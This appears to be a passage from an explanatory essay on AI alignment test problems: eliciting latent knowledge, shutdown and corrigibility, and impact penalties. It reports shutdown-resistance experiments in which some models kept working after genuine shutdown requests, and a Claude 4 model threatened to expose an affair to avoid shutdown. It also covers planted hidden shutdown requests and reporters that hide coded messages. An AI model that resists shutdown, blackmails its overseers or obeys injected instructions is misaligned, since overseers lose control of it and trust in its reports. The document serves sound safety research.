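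The second counterexample seems more contrived than the first, and a breaker who may choose any possible world has a large advantage. ARC thought that some of its proposals had exposed weaknesses in the breaker's position. In December 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited the public to play as builders. It offered $5,000 for any strategy that handled all the counterexamples published by then, and up to $50,000 for an especially promising one. An entry could win without solving the problem, as long as the breaker needed a new idea to defeat it.

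The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. No proposal won a $50,000 prize. ARC had already considered most of the approaches, and it published counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

Sam Marks won one of the prizes for proposing to require that a reporter's answers change smoothly. A thief might slide a fake picture in front of the camera in one second, then try again in half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the picture goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator's answer is "gone" every time, but the human simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "safe" on the tenth attempt, although hardly anything in the vault has changed. Developers could penalise such jumps, but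 they would have to measure how similar two situations are by comparing the predictor's internal states, and the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes it but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump and be penalised.

Many other winners suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The human simulator's answers leave out much of what the predictor knows, so they should help less. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses its answers as a code. For example, if people can't check what is happening on the far side of the Moon, the reporter can make up answers about it that carry a message to the second AI.

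### Gliders in the Game of Life

ARC's next approach was to look for the reason behind a pattern in the predictor's output. Christiano explained this approach with a smaller puzzle in the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022). The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead, and simple rules determine each cell's next state from its neighbours. A glider is an arrangement of five live cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps.

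Some scientists can't see the grid and don't know the rules. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal, and each reports whether its own cell is alive. Each sensor is active on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would be active exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01% of steps, 100 times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider. They also train a model that predicts the sensor readings well, and it happens to work by simulating the grid. The glider stands for the diamond, and anything else that sets off both sensors stands for a thief with a photograph.

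To find gliders in the model, a program searches for an argument that explains why the pattern is so common. One such argument is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance at the start, nothing gets in their way, and they reach A and then B. Christiano estimates that this would produce the pattern on about 0.004% of steps. That is 40 times the rate expected from coincidence but less than half the observed rate, partly because gliders can also form later. The program can test a new case by checking whether the five cells appeared and whether their path was clear. Christiano told a reader that the scientists don't need to understand the argument, but they do need access to the inside of their model.

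A more complete argument would also cover rare causes. Perhaps gliders explain 99.99% of the connection between the sensors, and a growing pattern called an acorn explains the rest. The scientists could require an argument to explain at least 99.9% of the connection in their training data. They would then treat a new case as suspicious if at least one argument that meets this requirement doesn't cover it. An argument about gliders alone meets the requirement but doesn't cover acorns, so the program would flag every acorn.

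It also flags some real gliders. A glider gun is a pattern that keeps producing gliders, and if no guns appeared in the training data, their gliders have an unfamiliar origin. In the vault, it could similarly raise the alarm whenever the AI protected the diamond in a new way. Christiano suggests looking for the latest event that explains both sensors, which would be the glider's journey and not its creation, but he isn't sure this will work. The search could also flag every new case, because each has some unusual detail, such as a particular cell being alive, and an argument restricted to cases without that detail would make it look suspicious. Christiano hopes that a good definition of an argument will rule out such arguments.

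The last part of the essay applies the method to Yudkowsky's strawberry. Christiano changes the task to putting a real strawberry on a plate. He wants to be able to check the result even if the AI has to fight a military campaign to protect a convoy carrying the last strawberry on Earth. Strawberries are red, have seeds on the outside and taste a certain way, and these properties usually occur together because strawberries grow from strawberry plants. An object counts as a strawberry if its properties occur together for the usual reason. The test should therefore accept a berry that a robot picks in a field and reject a convincing imitation from a laboratory.

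An atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry also fails, since its properties occur together only because a machine copied them. Christiano first thought this was a bug, then decided it was right. If he asked an AI to move him across town, he wouldn't want it to kill him and build a perfect copy at the destination. He thinks his approach could also define the cell-for-cell match in Yudkowsky's original task, but he finds that more complicated and less important.

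### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Researchers have since tried to get hidden knowledge out of language models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. Another language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret using various techniques. Some involved reading the model's internal states, but the most effective only required writing the opening words of a reply and letting the model continue.

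This is useful for finding secrets that a model can put into words. But Cywiński and colleagues had planted the secrets, so they could tell whether a guess was correct, and all the secrets were facts that people understand. The vault's owner has no known answer to check a guess against, and the predictor may never have represented the theft in words.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests looking inside the model, and *MechELK* (2026) describes a way to do it. The method locates internal features that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, alters them to test whether they affect the model's answers, then strengthens them to bring the knowledge out. The paper claims to find hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. This figure alone doesn't show how often the method would "find" knowledge that a model lacks. It is also an average over questions the researchers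 chose, while ARC's breaker needs only one case where the method fails.

Other experiments test how models generalise from flawed feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's answers. The strong model avoided some of the weaker model's errors and copied others, so it behaved partly like each of ARC's reporters. The paper's own method is to describe the evaluator, including its faults, in every training prompt, then tell the finished model that an ideal evaluator will judge it.

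In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights judged whether a user had added two single-digit numbers correctly. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing. Some models saw a label describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and others did not. At the end, the researchers gave the models trained with labels a new one, for an evaluator who gave no credit for false agreement. Their false-agreement rate averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. Six of the nine labelled runs learned to use the label, and the other three remained about as agreeable as before.

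Harris and colleagues also trained a model on politically slanted text, with labels naming the slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. An automated judge rated 64.8% of its paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training text had no labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before the slanted training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

Harris and colleagues call these small demonstrations, and the addition test is much easier than the vault problem. Whenever *s* was below 1, the model already earned more by telling the truth, so training had rewarded the behaviour that the new label was meant to produce. In the vault problem, nobody can reward a reporter for revealing thefts that no person can detect. When ARC judged the contest, it had also considered labelling feedback by the quality of the evaluator. Its counterexample was a model that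 learns how people produce the labels at each level of quality, then behaves badly when asked about a level that never occurred in training. If told that its evaluator is perfect, such a reporter might still describe only what an exceptionally careful person would conclude from the video.

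## Filling a cauldron and accepting an off switch

An owner who learns that the vault's AI let a thief take the diamond will want to switch the AI off. Whether the AI would allow this is a separate test problem, which researchers often explain with the example of filling a cauldron. In a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) took the example from the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" scene in *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom keeps fetching water after the cauldron is full, floods the workshop and carries on when Mickey tries to stop it. Soares thought this was fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

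### Why the broom keeps pouring

In Soares's version, Mickey writes a program instead of casting a spell. The program predicts how well each action would score and picks one with a high expected score. The scoring rule is:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, and 0 if it is not

This seemingly modest goal goes wrong in the same way as the bank deposit. The broom can't be certain the cauldron is full, because there might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. It will keep pouring for another hour if that would raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%.

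Mickey cares about more than the cauldron. Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a set of slides, gives him 1 point for a full cauldron, −10 for a flooded workshop, 0.2 if the result is funny and −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, with many more terms left unwritten. If the extra hour is certain to flood the workshop and nobody laughs, the two scores move in opposite directions:

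| Plan | Broom's expected score | Mickey's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after filling the cauldron once | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Pour for another hour | 0.9999 | −9.0001 |

Even if Mickey added a penalty for the flood to the broom's scoring rule, the broom would still use any spare resources to make it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, in some way the rule doesn't forbid. Soares contrasts this kind of goal with what he calls a task, which has limits on space, time, how fully it can be met and how much effort it takes. He gives no formula for these limits, but the cauldron shows roughly what each would do. A limit on space would restrict the goal to this cauldron, and a limit on time would restrict it to whether the cauldron is full at noon. A limit on how fully the goal can be met might count anything above 99% as complete success. A limit on effort might allow the broom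 no more than twenty buckets.

None of these limits would be enough alone. A broom with a noon deadline can pour until noon. If everything above 99% scores the same, flooding the workshop scores no better than stopping, but also no worse. A penalty for effort would break the tie. If each extra bucket loses the broom 0.001 points and can add at most 0.0009, the broom stops. But it might still divert a stream through the workshop, since that uses no buckets. This is one reason researchers have looked for a general penalty on side effects. Soares also wants the limits to apply to every part of the program. For example, a subroutine that tries to use as little memory as possible could pursue that goal without limit even if the broom's main goal were bounded.

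### Paying the broom to switch off

Now suppose that Mickey has a button that suspends the broom. Under the original rule, the broom scores 0 if it is suspended while the cauldron is empty. If the broom thinks there is a 50% chance that Mickey will press the button before the cauldron is full, hiding the button roughly doubles its expected score. The broom therefore has a reason to prevent Mickey from switching it off, even if it doesn't fear being switched off.

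Mickey might therefore give the broom 1 point for a full cauldron if he doesn't press the button, and 1 point for suspending itself if he does. Soares points out that suspending is probably easier than filling a cauldron. If the broom is 99.9% sure of filling it and 99.999% sure of suspending itself, its expected score is higher when Mickey presses the button, so it has a reason to make him press it, perhaps by frightening him.

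Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove that either mistake can happen whenever the two rewards are out of balance. Take an AI whose normal work is worth 10 points if nobody presses the button, and suppose that interfering with the button costs it 1 of those points. The operators have a 50% chance of pressing the button if the AI leaves it alone, 10% if the AI blocks them and 90% if it provokes them. With these invented figures, the AI's expected scores are:

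| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the operators | Provoke the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The AI leaves the button alone only if the reward is close to 10. But if the AI later wins a lottery and its normal work becomes worth 1,000, a reward of 10 is far too low and the AI will block the button.

Soares and colleagues would rather remove the AI's reason to interfere than penalise it for interfering. With a penalty, they expect the AI to look for ways of influencing its operators that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. If a toaster design burns the bread, they say, nobody should fix it by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

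### Making the AI indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong instead proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a good switch between two goals should give the AI no incentive to cause or prevent its use, but an incentive to keep the switch working even if the AI can rewrite itself.

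Soares and colleagues put a version of the idea into a model with three steps. The AI takes an action a₁, observes whether the operators press the button, and takes a final action a₂. U_N is the utility function for normal work and U_S is one that rewards shutting down. The observation is *o*, and the AI maximises:

U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does

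The correction term f has to make both cases equally valuable on average, whatever the AI does first. Setting the two averages equal and solving for f gives:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

Once the operators have pressed the button, a₁ is in the past and f is a fixed number. It can't affect which final action scores highest, so the AI shuts down. To see what happens before then, let *p* be the probability of a press after a₁:

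EU(a₁) = (1 − p) × E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] + p × (E[U_S | pressed; a₁] + f(a₁)) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]

The expected score no longer depends on *p*, so the AI gains nothing by changing *p*. With the figures from the table and 1 point from U_S for shutting down, f is 10 − 1 = 9 if the AI leaves the button alone, and the expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 10. Blocking the operators lowers the value of normal work to 9, so f is 8 and the expected score is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (1 + 8) = 9. Provoking them also scores 9, so the AI leaves the button alone. If it wins the lottery, f rises to match.

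### Where indifference fails

The same cancellation leaves the AI with no reason to keep its shutdown working. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machines respond to the stop signal takes a little extra time, so that normal work is worth 9.999 instead of 10. Machines that ignored the signal after a shutdown would cause a disaster, which U_S scores at −1,000. For software that ignores the signal, f is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, and the AI's score after a press is −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. The AI therefore expects 10 points whether or not anybody presses the button, so it won't give up even 0.001 points to make the machines safe.

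In his Google talk, Soares described this as equivalent to setting the probability of a button press to zero. Such an AI won't tamper with its button, but it will approve an update that deletes the button's code, because the code seems useless.

The AI may also use the button to protect its score from bad luck. Suppose its normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails. If the AI just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the normal goal's average value when the button isn't pressed is 10. The correction term gives the AI the same 10 after tails, so the AI builds the arm because doing so raises its expected score from 5 to 10.

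An arm that presses a button is harmless, but Soares and colleagues worry about an AI that can't reach its button and commits to doing something destructive whenever things go badly, so that people will shut it down. They thought a different way of reasoning about actions might fix this. The problem with the machinery looked harder to solve, because it comes from the compensation that makes indifference work. Armstrong's version avoids that problem but still makes an AI act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

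Even a perfect way of combining the two goals would require a definition of shutting down. An AI constructing a building might endanger people if it released its machines immediately. If it has to dismantle everything first, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. The broom could also start a second program to fill the cauldron and then suspend itself.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, which is one of the incentives that indifference is supposed to remove. If the AI escaped human control and reached its off switch, it would shut itself down, which would also warn people that it had become capable of escaping. The main danger is that an AI that can't reach the switch will manipulate people into using it, as the broom does when it frightens Mickey. The paper argues that this danger is less serious than Soares and his co-authors thought.

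### Thornley's theorems

Soares and his colleagues assumed that the AI maximises a utility function. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) found much the same difficulty with weaker assumptions. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that an agent that prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button will try to prevent a press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause a press. The theorem covers agents that meet several conditions, such as thinking at least one step ahead and having no preference about tampering with the button for its own sake.

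An agent that never had a preference about shutdown would escape this result. Thornley shows why a useful agent will usually have such a preference, using the example of an agent built to discover facts. The agent can have a short life or a long one, can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, and prefers more facts in lives of the same length. Pairing each short life with each long one gives 36 pairs. If the agent always either prefers one option or values both exactly equally, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, so it prefers one life to the other in at least 30.

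His remaining theorem connects an agent's patience with its resistance to shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather discover 4 facts now and 7 later than 5 now and 5 later. Suppose it would also rather discover 5 now and 5 later than discover 5 now and then shut down. It must then prefer 4 now and 7 later to 5 now and a shutdown, so it will give up a fact now to avoid being shut down later. A more patient agent will give up more. This is awkward because people usually want agents that can plan ahead.

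### An agent that ignores how long it will run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, avoids the theorems by dropping the condition that the agent can rank every pair of options. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. He defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. People can have similar gaps in their preferences. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

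An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley replies that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, there is some chance of a short life and some chance of a long one, so it really chooses between different probabilities of the same lengths. He gives an example in which the agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting shutdown uses up the time to make one:

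| Action | Shut down after 1 step | Shut down after 2 steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares 1.8 with 1.2 and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both columns, so the agent allows it, even though its goal is useless to people. Thornley calls this neutrality, and proves that an agent that meets his conditions will never give up anything it values to change how long it is likely to run.

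The proof doesn't apply if resisting takes no time, energy or other resources. Resisting will usually take at least some, so this may be a small gap. Thornley also deliberately leaves out other parts of corrigibility, such as repairing a broken off switch and accepting changes to the agent's design.

The proposed training gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time, and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Cullen and colleagues tried this on agents that collect coins on a small grid. The agents learned to choose each length almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever length they chose.

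Thorstad objects that such agents waste opportunities. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button that adds three more. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 1,000, an ordinary agent always plays the long game, while a neutral agent plays it half the time and averages about 500 coins. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since an agent that keeps itself running longer whenever that earns more coins has the same reason to block its off switch. But an agent can also try to keep running without resisting shutdown. A neutral delivery robot would have no reason to wait for a lorry to pass before crossing the road, unless its designers treated being crushed differently from being shut down.

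Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show shutdown to be difficult when it matters, because they describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an AI could learn from an urgent shutdown request that continuing would be disastrous, and if it cares about people's wishes, it would then want to stop.

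This depends on what the AI cares about. Mickey's alarm gives the broom no information about whether the cauldron is full. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about an AI that has to learn what gives people the most internal satisfaction. It might pay close attention to evidence about whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The theorems show what follows if developers fail to instil the right kind of concern, but Thorstad is right that they don't establish that real AI systems will be so indifferent to human wishes.

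### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that an AI should have no goal that could compete with corrigibility. In *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, the AI's only aim is to keep its operators able to understand and correct it. It would fill a cauldron because they asked, and warn them if the workshop was about to flood. Making the building machines obey a stop signal would be part of its goal, not a setback to some other goal. Harms also hopes that people could recover from a near miss, because an AI that was almost corrigible would help them find its remaining faults.

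That hope assumes the AI's mistake isn't about correction itself. An AI that misunderstood what correcting it means might help people fix every mistake except that one. Thornley's reasons for preferring a simpler target also apply here. Thornley notes that an AI resists shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying them. This distinction depends on complicated human preferences, so it is hard to train an AI to follow it and to check whether it does.

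An AI can also pursue a single goal too far. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an AI told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. An AI that was corrigible in Harms's sense should stop checking when told to, so this objection matters mainly if training produces a cruder form of corrigibility. Even if training works perfectly, an AI that serves its operators so faithfully would also serve operators with terrible aims.

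### Do language models let people switch them off?

Researchers can test today's models on a mild form of the shutdown problem. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. As Thorstad describes the experiment, a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

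The models had been told to solve the problems and had no reason to think the shutdown mattered. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

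Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were still unclear. According to Thorstad, they told three leading models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next task and so letting the script run. All resistance disappeared, even when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system.

This is good evidence that the models weren't trying to preserve themselves. But the broom isn't trying to preserve itself either, and a model that gets round a shutdown script to finish its maths problems is acting much as the broom does. Clear instructions mostly stopped the models, though, whereas the broom's scoring rule gives it no reason to obey. Thorstad adds that Palisade's study used a single harmless task, and that most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from one model. He also mentions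 a test with more menacing results, in which a Claude 4 model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested a wider range of situations. They cut off recorded sessions of AI agents at work, inserted a request to shut down and recorded how a model responded. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. They used 50 sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers working with AI). With seven models, six kinds of request and ten cut-off points in each session, this came to 63,000 tests.

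Models failed to comply in 0.8% of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4% of the SWE-chat tests. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures, and another in which they hid a shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. Obeying a hidden request would be a mistake, since anyone might have put it there. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

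| Model | Failed to comply, signature available | Failed to comply, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

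Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be caution about who is giving the order. Fable 5 ignored 23% of unsigned requests, but it complied with every request it could check and almost never obeyed a hidden one. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed unsigned requests far more often, which meant a stranger could usually stop it. These results support the DeepMind researchers' view that unclear instructions explain a large part of the earlier results.

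Doubts about whether a shutdown request is genuine don't explain all the failures. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. When told to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In the SWE-bench tests, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, and models more often said that they were nearly finished.

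These explanations resemble the broom's concern with its last bucket, but a model's stated reason may not be its real one, and models gave no reason in about half of the SWE-bench failures. The benchmark tests also didn't carry out the commands that models proposed, so they measured whether models were willing to continue, not whether they could defeat an off switch. In most benchmark failures, the model issued the next command for its task without refusing or asking for more time, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

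## Doing nothing, and measuring how much was changed

The simplest of the test problems is to make an AI do nothing once somebody has pressed its off switch. A machine without power passes, and so does a rock, as Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* acknowledges. The problem it poses is therefore to find a utility function that makes a generally intelligent agent switch itself off and do nothing else. The agent has to be running and capable of much more, and its goal has to be the reason it does nothing else. Yudkowsky told an audience in 2016 that nobody had such a utility function yet, though he thought someone might have one in six months. In a harder version, the agent would safely abandon everything it had started and save itself to disk with its log files intact.

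### Asking for nothing

The simplest idea is to make the AI indifferent to everything by giving every outcome the same utility, say 0. Then:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × 0 = 0

Every action scores the same, so the AI has no reason either to take over the world or to refrain from doing so. Its behavior depends on how its program breaks ties. If the program takes the first action on a list and the programmers have put "send no commands" at the top, the AI does nothing, but only because of the order of the list. If the program picks at random, an AI connected to a thousand robots will send them random commands.

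The programmers could instead reward the AI for being off. This has the same problem as the bank deposit, because the AI can never be quite certain that it will stay off. Arbital's *Shutdown problem* warns of an AI that absorbs all the matter in the universe to make absolutely sure that the original AI stays shut down.

A more natural request is to leave the world as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. To make this exact, researchers choose a null action that counts as doing nothing, such as printing an empty line. They then penalise the AI for any difference between the world it produces and the world after the null action. Arbital's *Low impact* considers measuring how far each atom ends up from its average expected position after the null action. Suppose a ball on a ridge will roll one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal probability. Its average position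 is the top of the ridge. The ball ends up a metre from the top if the AI does nothing but stays there if the AI holds it in place, so the AI scores better by holding it. The same rule would favour holding every cloud and every person near their average positions, which would take an enormous amount of work.

The programmers could avoid this by assuming the same chance events in both worlds, so that a ball that would roll left in one also rolls left in the other. The null action would then score exactly zero, and no other action could score better. That may be enough for an AI whose only job is to do nothing, but an AI that has a job to do and should otherwise leave things alone is a harder case.

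### Yudkowsky's distance penalty

In his talk slides, *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the cauldron-filling robot a score of 1 − Impact if the cauldron is full and 0 − Impact if it is empty. The next step is to find an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an AI's action changes the world.

His first attempt counts the things the robot's action affects. This works while the robot has a crude model of the world in which most things are unconnected. Once the robot learns about gravity, it realises that moving any particle moves every other particle slightly. If there are N particles, every action has an impact of N. Subtracting N from every action's score doesn't change the order of the scores, so the robot floods the workshop as if it had no penalty. Arbital points out that such an AI could behave well throughout testing and become dangerous only after it understood more physics.

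Yudkowsky's second attempt measures how far things move:

Impact(a) = Σ ‖xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(∅)‖

Here ∅ is the null action, xᵢ(a) is the value of feature *i* of the world after action *a*, and the bars stand for the distance between the two values. Suppose the features are the litres of water in the well, in the cauldron and on the floor. Filling a 50-litre cauldron takes 50 litres from one place and adds 50 to another, for an impact of 100. Pouring another 1,000 litres on the floor raises the impact to 2,100. The programmers also have to decide how many points each unit of impact costs. With the probabilities of success from the earlier example, the scores are:

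| Cost of each unit of impact | Do nothing | Fill once and stop | Keep pouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | −1.001 | −41.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.899 | −1.1001 |
| 0.0000001 | 0 | 0.99899 | 0.99969 |

The robot does nothing when the distance penalty is highest, floods the workshop when it is lowest, and behaves properly in between. But the slides list three ways the penalty can go wrong even when it is set at a sensible level.

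One is offsetting, in which the AI cancels the good effects of its work. Suppose it has to cure a patient's cancer, and the features are whether the patient has a tumour and whether the patient is alive a year later. Without the AI, the patient has a tumour and dies. Curing the patient changes both features, for an impact of 2, but curing the cancer and then making sure the patient still dies has an impact of only 1. Arbital gives the larger-scale example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills other people to keep the world's annual death toll the same.

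The programmers could exempt everything that follows from completing the task from the impact measure. But if the task is to paint all cars pink, and the paint consists of tiny machines that copy themselves, the exemption would cover whatever the machines later consumed. Arbital considers allowing only the consequences that most ways of doing the job would have. The AI could then let people notice the pink cars, which nearly any paint would cause, but couldn't use paint that consumes bystanders. This rule fails for an AI told to shut down a nuclear power station, because people would want it to release less radioactivity than is typical. If programmers have to sort good consequences from bad ones, an impact measure loses its main attraction, since "change little" seemed simpler to define than "do no harm". Even then, people could use a reliable measure to list a plan's largest effects and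 decide whether to approve them.

Chaos causes another failure. Small disturbances to the weather grow until every molecule of air is somewhere else, so any action eventually has an enormous impact on the atmosphere. Once an AI has incurred the penalty for that impact, the penalty no longer discourages it from moving the air wherever it likes. Arbital's examples include deliberately causing a hurricane and destroying a target with lightning.

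A possible fix is to count only the effects that the AI can foresee. Suppose a hurricane forms whenever a million fair coin tosses produce an odd number of heads. Turning over one coin always changes the result, but for anyone who can't see the other coins, the chance of a hurricane is still 50%. The AI would not be penalized for turning over the coin, but it would be penalized for lightning that it aimed. This distinction seems right for weather but works badly for poison, since an AI could release some without penalty as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) add that an AI could lower its penalty by changing its own model of the world to predict smaller effects.

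The last failure on the slides is stasis, in which the AI works hard to keep everything else from changing. It might alter its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done after the null action, or spread across galaxies to keep distant matter on its expected course. It could also build a weather-control system during its first job so that its later jobs don't disturb the weather.

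A penalty can also cause trouble if it can become too large. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky reacted with alarm when someone wrote an impact penalty on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero, which would make the penalty enormous. If there is one chance in a trillion that the penalty is 10²⁰, the expected penalty is 100 million points, and the AI would spend all its effort making remote possibilities even more remote.

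### What "nothing" is compared with

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separate two choices that designers of any such penalty have to make. They have to choose a baseline state to compare the actual state of the world with, and a way to measure the difference. The baseline could be the state of the world when the AI started, the state it would be in if the AI had never acted, or the state it would be in if the AI had done nothing at this step only.

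Their example is a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Suppose the vase would break at step 2 and the episode lasts five steps. The agent loses a point for each step at which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. If it puts the vase back at step 2, the vase breaks at step 3. For the step-by-step baseline, the agent instead loses a point for each action that changes whether the vase will eventually break. The penalties are:

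| Plan | Starting state | Never having acted | Doing nothing at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the vase off and leave it | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Take the vase off, then put it back | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose an agent earns 5 points for taking the vase off. If its effects are measured against never having acted, it scores 1 for leaving the vase safe and 4 for putting it back, so it collects its reward and then lets the vase break. This is the same mistake as curing a patient and then killing them. The other two baselines avoid it.

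Comparing the world with its starting state penalises any change, including those the agent has nothing to do with, though the starting state looks like the best choice in the vase example. Krakovna and colleagues replace the vase with a dish of sushi on its way to a hungry customer. If the customer eats the sushi, the world will no longer match its starting state, so the agent has a reason to snatch the dish away.

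The step-by-step baseline handles both cases if the agent looks ahead. If it doesn't, the comparison shows no difference when the agent puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase is whole at that moment either way. By the time the vase breaks, the breaking counts as something that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two predicted futures: one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from the start of that step.

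Doing nothing is sometimes disastrous. If an AI is driving a car along a winding road, the null action at every moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the AI is not penalized for spilling it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues say this is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Some offsetting is also useful. A robot that opens a door to fetch the groceries should close it afterwards, but the step-by-step baseline counts closing the door as a second disturbance.

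### Measuring lost and gained abilities

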